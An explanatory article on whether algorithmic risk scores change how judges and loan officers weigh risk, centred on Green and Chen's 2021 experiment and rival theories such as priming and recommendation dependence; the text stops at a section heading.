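# How risk assessment tools change the weight people give to risk in pretrial release and loan decisions

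## Estimating risk and deciding what to do about it

A risk assessment tool is a statistical model that estimates how likely a person is to do something an institution wants to avoid, such as missing a court date or defaulting on a loan. It produces a score that a judge or official reads before deciding what to do. US courts assess more than one million defendants a year with such tools before trial, according to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026). Governments adopt the tools expecting better estimates of risk to lead to better decisions, but this may not happen if the score also changes how much weight the reader gives to risk. Green and Chen (2021) found such a change in an experiment with laypeople, reported in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*.

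*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man whom police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested in August 2018 on two drug possession charges, two traffic violations and a gun charge. A judge set bail at $7,500, which the man could not pay, so he spent the next 83 days in jail awaiting trial. Suppose that two judges had read his file and agreed that, if released, he had a 30% chance of missing court or being arrested again. That figure is invented, but it is close to the rate in Green and Chen's data, where 29.8% of the 47,141 felony defendants released by courts in large urban counties did one or the other. The two judges could still disagree about what a 30% risk justifies. One might release him because he will probably come back and no court has convicted him of anything, while the other might hold him because she thinks the risk is too high.

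Two loan officers can agree on an applicant's risk and still make different decisions. For example, a low-income homeowner asks a government programme for $14,000 to repair her roof, and both officers put her chance of default at 30%. One rejects the application to protect public money, while the other approves it because the programme exists for people whom banks turn away.

Green and Chen divide such decisions into two stages. First, the decision-maker estimates the chance of the bad outcome. This estimate is the *perceived risk*, whether or not a tool informed it. Second, the decision-maker weighs the perceived risk against everything else that matters and acts. The *decision rule* is how a person gets from perceived risk and other considerations to an action (Green and Chen call this the decision-making process). The *harsh decision* is detaining the defendant or rejecting the loan.

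### What the two decisions weigh

According to the National Center for State Courts' *Pretrial Release*, a US judge can release defendants on their own promise to return, release them under conditions such as monitoring, set money bail, or detain them without bail. Courts have reason to favour the stricter options because they want defendants to appear for trial and, in most states, also want to protect particular people and the wider community from new crimes.

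The judge must weigh these against the defendant's liberty, the ability to mount a legal defence, and the hardship that jail brings to the defendant and the family. Someone can lose a job after a few days in jail, McKay notes, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty, which raises the chance of conviction. The American Bar Association calls detention before trial "harsh and oppressive" (quoted by the civil rights organisation LDF, 2020). The law also favours release. The Supreme Court has held that "liberty is the norm". Forty-eight states presume release for all but a specified few defendants, according to the National Association for Public Defense's *Joint Statement in Support of the Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*. But a presumption of release does not specify how much risk would outweigh it, so the judge has to decide.

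Government home-improvement loans involve a similar conflict. The lender can reduce defaults by turning down risky applicants. But the US government offers these loans to support low-income people who cannot get affordable credit from a bank, and to promote equity, economic development and stable neighbourhoods. Low-income applicants tend to be riskier, so an official who gives default more weight turns away more of the people the programme is meant to help. Green and Chen knew of no government that used a risk assessment tool for this kind of loan. They chose this setting because private lenders commonly use such tools and governments already use similar ones to allocate other resources.

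### How developers build the tools, and how well they predict

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, report that most risk assessment tools in criminal justice use classical statistics rather than machine learning. Developers examine records of past defendants to find which characteristics were associated with missed hearings or new arrests, then assign each characteristic points based on the strength of that link.

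The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), one of the best-known American tools, uses nine factors covering age, the current charge, criminal record and past court attendance. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed it from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by APPR, the organisation that helps courts adopt the tool. Four of the factors determine the score for missing court. In the NACDL's *PSA Scoring Grids*, a pending charge, any previous conviction and a missed court date more than two years old each add one point. One missed date in the last two years adds two points, and two or more add four. A table converts the total into a score from 1 to 6. A second set of factors gives a score for new arrests on the same scale, and a third produces only a yes-or-no flag for violence, according to APPR's *How the PSA Works*.

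Tools differ in what they show the decision-maker. Kentucky's 2011 tool had twelve questions worth up to 24 points. Seven of those points were for a new charge while another case was pending. Judges saw only whether the total was low, moderate or high. Green and Chen built tools for their experiment that displayed a percentage.

Researchers usually measure accuracy with the *area under the curve*, or AUC, which is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who later has the bad outcome than to a randomly chosen person who does not. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool has an AUC of 1. A systematic review cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 across six pretrial tools. Green and Chen's two tools fall in the same range, at 0.67 for defendants and 0.69 for loans.

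*Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) checked the PSA against 10,872 felony cases in New Mexico.

| What the PSA predicted | AUC | Outcome at the lowest score, or without the flag | Outcome at the highest score, or with the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing court | 0.713 | 90.0% appeared | 48.5% appeared |
| New criminal activity | 0.678 | 92.0% had none | 59.6% had none |
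| New violent criminal activity | 0.584 | 95.3% had none | 87.3% had none |

The scores separate higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones, but only loosely. Nearly half of the defendants with the worst score for missing court still came to court. The violence flag is a much weaker predictor, and about seven in eight of the people flagged had no new violent offence on record.

Part of the problem is that violence is rare. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* explains that the share of correct flags depends on how common the outcome is and on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the tool flags people who will commit the act than people who will not. In the New Mexico figures, the tool flagged roughly 28% of those who went on to commit a violent offence and 12% of those who did not, a ratio of about 2.4. Because only 6% of defendants went on to commit a violent offence, a ratio that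 low leaves most flags wrong, and rescaling the scores without reordering them cannot improve it. The Berkman Klein Center's *Technical flaws pretrial risk assessments raise grave concerns* (2019) had already announced an open statement in which 27 researchers argued that no available tool could adequately distinguish one person's risk of violence from another's.

Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the accuracy figures in all such studies cover only defendants whom judges released.

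### A predicted probability and a recommended action

Even if the tool were perfectly calibrated, so that exactly 48.5% of people with a score of 6 came to court, a judge would still have to decide what to do with a person who scores 6. Someone has to choose a *threshold*, the perceived risk above which the harsh decision follows, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat that choice as normative rather than empirical. With a lower threshold, judges jail more of the people who would have missed court, but also more of those who would have come. On their reading, strict and lenient judges differ partly in whether they would rather jail someone who would have come to court or release someone who would not.

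A *recommendation* makes this choice for the judge, or at least proposes an answer. APPR states that the PSA does not include a recommendation to release or detain. Each local court system writes its own Release Conditions Matrix, a table that matches scores to conditions of release. The same score can therefore lead to different conditions in different places, as Severson and colleagues point out. San Francisco, for example, sets a higher level of supervision for certain charges than the score alone would require.

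Kentucky shows how separate estimating risk can be from deciding what to do about it. In the spring of 2011, about 90% of cases there received a low or moderate score, yet judges released the defendants without money bail in only 32% of those cases. That June, the legislature recommended no money bail for defendants with low or moderate scores. McKay explains that the points table stayed the same, so the advice changed without any change in the predictions.

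Kentucky's legislators passed a law explicitly to change what judges did at a given level of risk. A judge who is shown only a probability gets no such instruction. If seeing the probability still changes what the judge does at a given level of risk, that change happens without anyone having proposed it.

### The case for the tools and the early worry

Supporters of risk assessment tools assume that a score improves the estimate of risk without changing the rule for acting on that estimate. Green and Chen find this assumption in policy documents and in court rulings that treat scores as information only. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2018), which developed the PSA, wrote that the tools give judges information "they can choose to consider — or not".

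Judges estimate risk whether or not they have a tool, and they do it unevenly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in which judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a predicted risk of 48%. In simulations, following an algorithm's ranking could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. These gains are upper limits, because the simulations replaced the judges' decisions instead of just informing them, but they suggest that bad estimates put many people in jail for no benefit.

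Accurate figures might also reassure judges. In New Mexico, 76% of the defendants appeared in court and 94% had no new violent offence. The Pretrial Justice Institute, which once backed the tools, had expected this kind of evidence to raise release rates, according to its *Updated Position on Risk Assessments*. Judges who see that a defendant is less risky than he seemed can release him without changing their views about liberty.

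Judges' freedom to ignore a risk score does not show that the score leaves their values unchanged. A judge may still come to care more about risk after reading it.

In July 2018 more than 100 organisations signed a statement of civil rights concerns about pretrial tools, as Route Fifty's *Pretrial Risk Assessments Come Under Fire From Civil Rights Groups* (2018) reported. Much of the statement dealt with race and the quality of arrest data. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments* sets out two of its arguments that concern how decision-makers respond to a risk estimate. The signatories warned that predicting failure instead of success may lead decision-makers to "perceive and treat the accused more harshly", and asked for wording such as an 80% likelihood of appearing at every hearing. They also objected to the label "high risk" because it makes the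 political question of how much risk justifies detention look like a finding.

Legal and technical scholars had raised a related concern, that a tool which reports only the chance of a bad outcome could lead people to give that outcome more weight in their decisions. Green and Chen cite Sonja Starr's 2014 article on sentencing and Green's 2018 paper on criminal justice reform for this concern. A PSA score, for example, doesn't account for the job a defendant will lose if detained or the children at home.

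At that stage the worry was a prediction, and a somewhat imprecise one, because "perceive and treat" covers two different effects. A frightening number might raise a judge's estimate of the risk, or it might leave the estimate unchanged but make the judge less willing to accept the risk. Only the second effect changes the decision rule.

### Two ways a decision rule can move

Imagine a graph with perceived risk along the bottom, from 0% to 100%, and the chance of a harsh decision up the side. A typical decision rule is a curve that climbs from left to right. Say that it passes through 15% when perceived risk is 20%, through 50% when perceived risk is 50%, and through 85% when perceived risk is 80%. (All the numbers in this sketch are invented.)

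The whole curve can shift upward, making the harsh decision more likely at every level of perceived risk. The same three people would then face a 30%, 70% and 93% chance of that decision, so even the person who seemed to pose almost no risk would do worse. Green and Chen call this becoming more *risk-averse*. Economists use that term for a dislike of uncertain outcomes in general, but here it refers only to the upward shift.

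Or the curve can become steeper, so that the three chances become 5%, 50% and 95%. The low-risk person is better off than before and the high-risk person is worse off. This is greater *sensitivity to risk*, meaning that the same difference in perceived risk now has a larger effect on the decision.

A lifted curve can be hard to spot from totals. If a tool lowers loan officers' estimates of applicants' risk but also makes the officers less tolerant of the remaining risk, the two changes can cancel out and the number of rejections may barely change. A steeper curve can raise or lower total detentions, depending on how many defendants are at low risk and how many are at high risk. Some people would welcome a steeper curve, because judges treated a 48% risk and a 75% risk much the same. But among the released defendants in Green and Chen's data, 33.1% of Black defendants missed court or had a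 new arrest, compared with 25.6% of white defendants, so a steeper curve can widen the racial gap in detention even if it reduces the total number of people detained.

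## Theories of why a score would change the decision rule

Decision theory gives the simplest exact version of a decision rule. It assumes that the judge wants to minimize the expected loss from mistakes. The judge can mistakenly detain a defendant who would have come to court and committed no new offence, which causes a loss cI, or mistakenly release one who then misses court or commits a new offence, which causes a loss cII. For a loan officer, cI is the loss from turning away someone who would have repaid, and cII is the loss from lending to someone who defaults.

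Suppose the judge puts the chance of a bad outcome at p. Releasing the defendant is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × cII. Detaining him is a mistake only if he would have behaved, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × cI. Release is cheaper when p is low and detention is cheaper when p is high. The two costs are equal at the threshold:

p* = cI / (cI + cII)

A judge who thinks a bad release is three times as bad as a needless detention has cI = 1 and cII = 3, which puts her threshold at 25%. She would detain a defendant with a 30% risk. A colleague who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad has a threshold of 50% and would release him. The threshold depends only on the ratio of cI to cII, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

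The formula can't supply the ratio. *How Bad Is Civil Commitment?* (1993) describes the same two possible mistakes in hospitalising people against their will because they seem dangerous: committing someone who would not have been violent, or leaving someone free who would. *Judicial decision thresholds for violence risk management* asked 26 judges where they would set the threshold for a short commitment of this kind, which nobody had asked policymakers before.

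A single judge who weighed the harms of detention and release the same way in every case would release everyone below 25% risk and detain everyone above it, so the curve of detention rate against risk would be a step. It slopes when judges weigh these harms differently or when the harms vary between cases. For instance, detaining a child's only carer does more harm than detaining someone who lives alone. If everyone's threshold falls, the whole curve rises.

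A tool that only provides information changes p but not the threshold. For example, the judge with the 0.25 threshold might estimate a defendant's risk at 35%, see a low score, lower her estimate to 15% and release him without changing her rule. The score changes her rule only if it changes how much weight she gives to one of the two mistakes. The theories differ on which mistake that is and whether the change depends on how high the score is.

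### An extra cost for going against the advice

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a designer who decides when a tool will recommend each action, and a decision-maker, such as a judge, who then receives the recommendation. The tool and the judge share some information, such as the defendant's record. The judge also learns things in the courtroom that the tool lacks, and the tool draws on patterns in thousands of past cases that the judge can't see. Under these assumptions alone, the advice can only help, because a judge who understands it ends up with a better estimate.

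They then assume that a mistake brings the judge a larger loss if she made it against the advice. She bears an extra loss if she releases a defendant against advice to detain and he then misses court, or if she detains him against advice to release and he would have come back. With cI = 1, cII = 3 and an extra loss of 1 in each case, the thresholds are as follows.

| Advice | Expected cost of detaining | Expected cost of releasing | Threshold |
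|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1 − p) × 1 | p × 3 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Release | (1 − p) × (1 + 1) | p × 3 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Detain | (1 − p) × 1 | p × (3 + 1) | 1/5 = 0.20 |

In general, the threshold is (cI + extra) / (cI + cII + extra) under advice to release and cI / (cI + cII + extra) under advice to detain.

The p in these formulas is the judge's estimate after she has considered the advice, so the shift in the threshold is in addition to any change in her estimate. If her final estimate is 30% with or without advice, she detains the defendant without advice but releases him if the tool advises release. At 22%, she releases him without advice but detains him if the tool advises detention. The same extra loss raises the threshold by 15 points but lowers it by only 5, because it doubles the loss from a needless detention but adds only a third to the loss from a bad release.

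McLaughlin and Spiess suggest two sources for the extra penalty for a mistake made against advice, one of which is institutional. A doctor who harms a patient after departing from accepted practice may face a malpractice suit, and a manager finds a bad hire harder to explain if the candidate did badly on a screening test. For judges, the penalty probably falls more heavily on mistaken releases. When a judge jails someone needlessly, nobody sees how that person would have behaved if released, so nobody complains. If only bad releases carry the extra penalty, advice to detain still lowers the threshold from 0.25 to 0.20, but advice to release leaves it at 0.25, so advice can shift the threshold only towards detention.

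The other source is psychological. In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge outcomes against a reference point and feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. If the reference point is the outcome of following the recommendation, a mistake made against it feels like a loss. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this produces their model, with each extra cost proportional to the original cost. If losses count double, the extra costs in the example become 1 and 3, and the thresholds become 0.40 and about 0.14.

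They also consider an institution that penalises every departure from the advice, including the correct ones. With a penalty of 1, the thresholds spread to 0.50 after advice to release and 0 after advice to detain, so a judge advised to detain would jail anyone who posed any risk at all. They think this kind of penalty is less psychologically realistic, and it can lead people to follow advice they know is wrong.

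Many tools show a probability without recommending a decision. The model still applies if the judge reads a high score as advice to detain, and the effect may grow with the score. In one version, the added penalty for a bad release rises in proportion to the score, while the added penalty for a needless detention falls. Using the same figures, the threshold for detention is 0.38 at a score of 10% and 0.22 at a score of 90%.

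### Withholding uncertain advice

If the judge knew that the recommendation came from a coin toss, she would learn nothing from it. But if departing from it still carried an extra penalty, her threshold would switch randomly between 0.40 and 0.20, and she would decide worse than with no tool. Real recommendations contain some information, but McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings even the best available recommendation policy does more harm than good. The distortion disappears when the judge is certain of the outcome and matters most in hard cases, which are also the cases where her own knowledge of the defendant would be useful.

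One remedy is to give the more distorting advice less often. If judges are afraid to release someone against advice to detain, the tool's designer should reserve that advice for higher-risk defendants than would otherwise be best. McLaughlin and Spiess show this for cases where judges' added reluctance to go against the advice is small, under some technical conditions.

A second remedy is to let the tool answer "don't know". A tool with only two possible recommendations has to advise either release or detention for every borderline defendant. A neutral answer indicates that the risk is middling and gives the judge no recommendation to go against, so her threshold stays at 0.25. In the worked example with no extra penalties, the best design splits the tool's signal into thirds: release, neutral and detain. When a bad release against advice carries an extra penalty, both cut-offs move up and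 the tool recommends detention for fewer defendants. With a well-chosen neutral band, the judge and the tool together can always do at least as well as either would alone.

If the tool shows probabilities, the designer can hide the scores in the middle range. This removes information, so it could only worsen the decisions of a judge who used scores purely as information. But a score just above the cut-off gives little information about which action is better, and it still makes the judge more likely to detain. In the example that McLaughlin and Spiess work through, hiding a narrow band of such scores prevents more harm than it causes.

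The remedy works only if judges treat a missing score as neutral, but a judge might take it as a sign of something bad. It also assumes that the designer and the judge agree about how bad each kind of wrong decision is. Kentucky's legislators and judges did not agree about this in 2011. McLaughlin and Spiess accept that in such a case, extra obedience to the tool may bring decisions closer to what the designer wants. Whether that is an improvement depends on whose view of the wrong decisions is right.

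### Priming and framing

Green and Chen based their hypothesis on research into priming and framing. In priming, exposure to an idea gives it more influence over a later choice. In framing, people choose differently when the same facts are presented as a loss rather than a gain. A score that shows only the risk of a missed hearing or default might have both effects, leading people to try harder to avoid those outcomes.

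In the formula, that is a rise in cII. If a loan officer who has just read the word "default" gives it a weight of 4 instead of 3, her threshold falls from 0.25 to 0.20. It falls for every applicant, including one whose score is only 10%, because she now gives more weight to defaults in general. The tool could have the same effect by making her think less about the applicant's leaking roof. Lowering cI from 1 to 0.75 also gives a threshold of 0.20, so her decisions alone could not show whether she fears default more or cares less about the repair.

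Training and experience don't make judges immune to framing. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2018), in *Gains, Losses, and Judges*, report eight studies with more than 1,000 judges, who decided hypothetical cases differently when the facts involved losses rather than forgone gains. The cases included a salary dispute, a breach of contract and a claim to a water right. None involved bail or a risk score, so the studies don't show that a score frames a decision.

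The same research suggests that loss framing could also make a judge more lenient. People will take excessive risks to avoid a certain loss, and Rachlinski and Wistrich found this in judges too. Detention is a certain loss of liberty, so a judge thinking of the defendant's loss might risk releasing the defendant. Loss framing makes her harsher only if she is thinking of a missed hearing or a new crime, though those are the losses a risk score draws attention to.

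Green and Chen cite experiments in which finance professionals became less willing to take risks after being primed to think about risk. They also report that loss aversion and priming affected finance professionals more than laypeople, and that longer experience in the job did not weaken the priming effect. Experienced loan officers may therefore also be susceptible to such a cue. But these experiments bear only on how strongly people avoid risk. They don't test how people weigh risk against someone else's need, because an investor choosing between assets has no applicant to consider, such as a homeowner who needs a roof.

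Other researchers have varied the wording of the risk figure. Scurich and John (2011) studied this in psychiatric commitment in *The Effect of Framing Actuarial Risk Probabilities on Involuntary Civil Commitment Decisions*, which Green and Chen cite as evidence that framing a decision around losses motivates people to avoid those losses. In *Communicating violence risk*, Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which clinicians were more likely to keep a patient in hospital when they read that "20 out of 100 patients" like him would be violent than when they read he was "20% likely" to be. The figures are equal, but a reader can picture twenty violent patients more easily than a percentage.

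If the "out of 100" wording makes clinicians more cautious because it is vivid, a vivid description of the violence should also make them more cautious. Monahan and colleagues tested this with 226 experienced psychologists. Both the "out of 100" wording and the vivid description led to more cautious decisions, but only among psychologists who worked in forensic facilities, which deal with patients from the criminal justice system.

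*Pretrial risk assessment, release recommendations, and racial bias* (2023), the test closest to the pretrial setting, gave 246 people who work in pretrial courts short case descriptions that stated the chance of either success or failure, as either a percentage or a frequency. Neither choice made an overall difference to whether participants recommended release with or without conditions. This counts against the civil rights groups' hope that predicting success instead of failure would make judges less harsh. It is weaker evidence against priming in general, because every description included some statement of risk, and reading any score at all may still make people think more about risk than reading none.

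Wording can also change people's estimates of risk without changing their decisions. In *Fairness, objectivity, and probability*, mock jurors who heard only that a defendant was a "medium" risk severely overestimated how likely he was to be violent, yet they made similar sentencing and release choices to jurors who heard the risk described in other ways. Evidence that wording changes perceived risk is therefore poor evidence that it changes decisions. The hospital experiments show a change in decisions, but not whether perceived risk changed. A clinician who keeps more patients after reading "20 out of 100" may think them more dangerous, or may have become less willing to accept the same danger.

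### Advice as cover against blame

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2025) models a judge who decides whether to set money bail and whose decisions can harm only her reputation. If she sets no bail and the defendant misses court or is arrested again, her leniency looks like a mistake. If she sets bail and he pays it but still misses court or is arrested again, she at least looks right to have been strict. If he can't pay and stays in jail, nobody can check whether jail was necessary. Jailing him still does some harm to her reputation in the model, or she would never be lenient.

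If this judge follows a recommendation to be lenient and the release goes badly, she can point to the recommendation, and part of the blame falls on whoever wrote it. In the first formula, the weight she gives to a bad release drops from 3 to, say, 2, and the threshold rises from 0.25 to about 0.33.

In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, lenient advice also makes judges more lenient, but it does so by raising the penalty for a needless detention. As they point out, needless detentions are hard to see, so an actual judge may face almost no penalty for one. The blame account doesn't need anyone to notice a needless detention, because in that account lenient advice lowers the penalty for a bad release, which everyone can see. Both accounts hold that a judge who releases a defendant against harsh advice faces more criticism than she would have with no advice.

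Albright offers some anecdotes in support. Judges in New York City often said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a person released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail did not fit the risk assessment. These anecdotes show that officials and their critics treat advice as relevant to blame, but not how often this concern changes a decision.

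Kentucky's reform allows a sharper test because it added a recommendation against money bail to risk levels that judges could already learn. If advice works only by informing judges, they should have set money bail as often as before. If it works by shifting blame, they should have set it less often for low- and moderate-risk defendants, who got the recommendation, but not for high-risk defendants, who didn't. Albright found that judges became much more lenient where the recommendation applied. This fits the blame-shifting theory, but also any other theory in which lenient advice raises the level of risk at which judges set money bail.

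The prospect of blame can affect a decision only if other people could hold the decision-maker responsible. It could matter a great deal to an elected judge and hardly at all to an anonymous volunteer in an online experiment. Priming and the reference-point version of recommendation dependence can occur even when nobody else will judge the decision.

### What each theory predicts

If seeing a score primes people to think about risk, they should apply a lower risk threshold for detaining any defendant or denying any applicant a loan. Detention or denial would then become more likely at every level of risk. The increase might be larger at high scores, if a score of 60% is more alarming than one of 10%, but there should be no decrease at low scores.

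Recommendation dependence pulls decisions towards the advice. If people read low scores as advice to be lenient and high scores as advice to be harsh, the curve becomes steeper. The blame account predicts more leniency under lenient advice and no change without advice. If judges also fear blame for defying a high score, the account also predicts a steeper curve.

The most useful evidence is therefore a fall in harsh decisions at low perceived risk, because priming alone cannot produce it. A rise at every level of perceived risk is harder to interpret. A bare percentage comes with no cutoff between lenient and harsh advice, so a cautious loan officer might take even a 15% chance of default as a warning. If she reads nearly every score as advice to reject, recommendation dependence lowers her threshold for nearly every applicant, and the result looks the same as priming. Green and Chen found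 a rise at every level in loan decisions, which either theory could explain. In pretrial decisions they found the steeper curve, with fewer detentions at low perceived risk.

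## How the 2021 experiment separated risk estimates from decision rules

Both findings compare people who perceive the same level of risk, but nobody can observe perceived risk directly. Showing scores to half of a group and counting the harsh decisions therefore could not have produced either finding.

Rejection rates alone can hide a change in how loan officers respond to risk. Suppose officers who haven't seen an applicant's score put her chance of default at 40% on average, and 40% of them reject her. Officers who have seen the score put the chance at only 20%, yet 40% of them reject her too. If officers without scores reject just 20% of the applicants who seem to pose a 20% risk, then officers who saw the score are twice as harsh at the same perceived risk. The opposite error is just as easy to make. When detentions rise after judges see scores, the judges may seem to be giving risk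 more weight, even if the scores have only raised their estimates of it.

Green and Chen needed data on both people's risk predictions and their decisions. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson note in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* that without data on what people believe, researchers often cannot tell rival models of choice apart. Courts don't produce such data, because judges announce decisions and not probabilities. Earlier experiments with law students and judges also recorded only decisions. Online experiments with laypeople tended to record predictions but no decisions, as *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) points out.

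### Separate groups for predictions and decisions

Green and Chen decided against asking participants for a risk estimate before each decision, because the question itself would make people think about risk, whether or not they saw a score. They acknowledge that asking would give the most accurate measure of the perceived risk behind each decision. But suppose that thinking about risk lowers a person's threshold from 25% to 20%. If the question has this effect on everyone, the groups with and without scores will both use the 20% threshold, and the experimenter will wrongly conclude that scores don't change the decision rule.

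Asking for an estimate does less harm in a study of predictions, because participants are already thinking about risk. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which people predict whether defendants will be rearrested, first alone and then with a model's advice. Green and Chen used the same order in one condition of an experiment they ran in March 2019 for *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*.

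For the 2021 study, Green and Chen instead had different people estimate risk and make decisions. They assigned half of the participants to pretrial cases and half to loans. Within each setting, half saw a risk score with every case and half saw none. Within each of those groups, 75% made decisions and 25% estimated risk, because the analysis needed more decisions than predictions.

Green and Chen then used the predictors' average estimate of each defendant's risk as a proxy for how risky decision-makers thought that defendant was. For decision-makers who saw the risk score, they averaged only the estimates of predictors who had also seen it, and for the rest they used predictors who hadn't. This avoided asking decision-makers about risk, but it assumes that their unstated estimates resemble the predictors' stated ones.

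### The participants

Green and Chen recruited 2,685 people in the United States over two weeks in May 2020 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. They analysed the 2,140 who finished and passed the quality checks, 1,040 in the pretrial setting and 1,100 in the loans setting. Most were white, about 60% were men, and about 82% had a college degree. The task took 19 minutes on average.

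Green and Chen worried that the pandemic, which had just begun, might have changed who worked on the site or how those people behaved. They had run a smaller trial in December 2019, in which 240 people judged 100 defendants, and they repeated it with 250 people and the same defendants just before the main experiment. The defendants' average risk estimates had a correlation of 0.94 between the two trials, and their detention rates had a correlation of 0.97. Across 8,070 decisions, Green and Chen found no statistically significant change in how detention depended on perceived risk or on seeing the score. Both trials used only pretrial cases, so they can't show whether the pandemic affected the loan results.

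### The cases and the two models

The defendants came from federal records of felony cases in large urban counties. The loan applicants came from 45,218 home-improvement loans made through Lending Club, a company that matched individual lenders with borrowers. Green and Chen used only defendants whom courts had released and loans that borrowers had either repaid or defaulted on, so they knew how each case had turned out.

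Green and Chen built one risk assessment tool for each setting with gradient boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The pretrial tool used a defendant's age, type of offence, number of past arrests, number of past convictions and any previous failure to appear in court. The loan tool used the applicant's income, credit score and home ownership, and the loan's size, interest rate, monthly payment and length. They trained each tool on 90% of the records and tested it on the rest, which produced the AUCs of 0.67 and 0.69. They aimed for tools about as accurate as those already in use, not the most accurate possible.

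Green and Chen chose 300 people for each setting from the test records. The loan applicants were a simple random sample. Privacy rules limited the defendants to people whose displayed details matched those of at least two others in the data, and the researchers weighted the selection by risk score. The chosen defendants resembled the full set in most respects, but more of them had missed court or been rearrested (36.0%, compared with 29.8% overall).

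The loan sample fits its setting less well, because its applicants had an average income of about $93,000, which seems high for a government programme for people who can't get affordable bank credit. Participants saw each applicant's income, so they may have felt less reason to approve a risky loan than a real official would. This affects how far the results apply to real programmes, but not the comparison between participants who saw scores and those who didn't, because both groups judged the same applicants.

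### What participants read and did

Participants began with a tutorial on their setting. It explained the main considerations in the decision, including some other than risk, so even those who saw no score knew that risk was one of several things to weigh. Those who would see scores also read what the tool predicted, what data it came from and how accurate it was. They were told they could use the tool however they liked. All participants had to answer several comprehension questions correctly before continuing, and Green and Chen discarded the data of anyone who needed more than four attempts.

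Each case appeared as a short written profile with seven details. Pretrial profiles included the defendant's race and gender, which the tool did not use. The tool's score was a percentage in steps of ten, such as 30%, with no advice about what to do. Decision-makers judged 30 cases, choosing whether to release or detain each defendant or whether to approve or reject each loan. Predictors estimated the risk in 40 cases, using the same scale as the tool.

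The design therefore tests the effect of seeing any score at all. The priming theory is about this effect, and testing it requires a comparison group that sees no score. A newer field experiment in college admissions, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), isolated the effect of the score's value by varying which of two equally defensible scores a reviewer saw for the same application. In the 2021 experiment, however, people who saw scores had also read about the tool, so any difference between the groups reflects the description and the scores together.

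### Paying for honest estimates

Every participant earned $3, and those who predicted risk could earn up to $1 more for accuracy. Participants who made decisions received no bonus, because no outcome could show whether they had balanced liberty and risk correctly.

The bonus used the *Brier score*, which the 2019 paper writes as:

score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it didn't. For an applicant who repaid, a prediction of 0% scores 1, 50% scores 0.75 and 100% scores 0.

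This formula pays the most, on average, when people state what they believe. Suppose a participant thinks an applicant has a 30% chance of default. If she says 30%, she has a 30% chance of scoring 0.51 and a 70% chance of scoring 0.91, by her own estimate, for an average of 0.79. She would average 0.70 by saying 0% and 0.75 by saying 50%. But a dollar spread over 40 predictions is only 2.5 cents each, so saying 50% instead of 30% would cost her about a tenth of a cent on average. Participants therefore had no financial reason to misstate their beliefs, but little financial reason to think hard about them.

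Each defendant or applicant received about 18 predictions with the score and about 18 without it. Predictions about the same person had a standard deviation of about 22 points. Averaging 18 of them reduces the standard error to about 5 points, so the perceived-risk figures are usable but approximate.

### Fitting the decision rule

With a perceived risk attached to every decision, Green and Chen could estimate the curve that links the two. They used logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. Leaving out some adjustments, their model is:

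log(p / (1 − p)) = b0 + b1 × R + b2 × S + b3 × R × S

Here p is the probability of a harsh decision. R is perceived risk in units of ten percentage points, so a 30% risk is R = 3. S is 1 if the participant saw scores and 0 if not. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, and a 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. The odds of a harsh decision depend on perceived risk and on whether the participant saw scores, and seeing scores can change the effect of perceived risk.

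The first two coefficients describe the rule people follow without a score. The coefficient b0 sets how often they make the harsh decision when perceived risk is zero, and b1 sets how much the odds of that decision rise with each additional ten points of perceived risk. If scores only improve estimates, b2 and b3 should both be zero. A score that lowers someone's estimate of risk will then make them less likely to make the harsh decision, but how likely they are to make it at any given estimate will stay the same.

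If b2 is positive and b3 is zero, the whole curve shifts upward, which represents risk aversion. For example, a b2 of 0.69 doubles the odds of a harsh decision at every level of perceived risk, so a 20% chance of a harsh decision becomes 33%, and a 50% chance becomes 67%.

A positive b3 makes the odds climb faster, which is greater sensitivity to risk. It doesn't by itself mean that low-risk people do better, because b2 still sets the difference at zero perceived risk. If b2 is zero or more, a positive b3 makes decisions harsher at every level above zero. Leniency at the low end requires a negative b2. With b2 at −1 and b3 at 0.2, for instance, seeing scores makes harsh decisions less likely below a perceived risk of 50% and more likely above it. (These coefficients are invented.)

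Green and Chen's full model also accounts for each participant making many decisions and each case coming up many times. It adjusts for the fact that some participants are harsher than others, some profiles attract harsher treatment than their perceived risk would suggest, and people may change as they work through 30 cases. Green and Chen left details such as age and credit score out of the main regression because they assumed these affect decisions through perceived risk. They fitted the model with Bayesian methods, and conventional methods led to almost identical conclusions.

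### Simulating four scenarios

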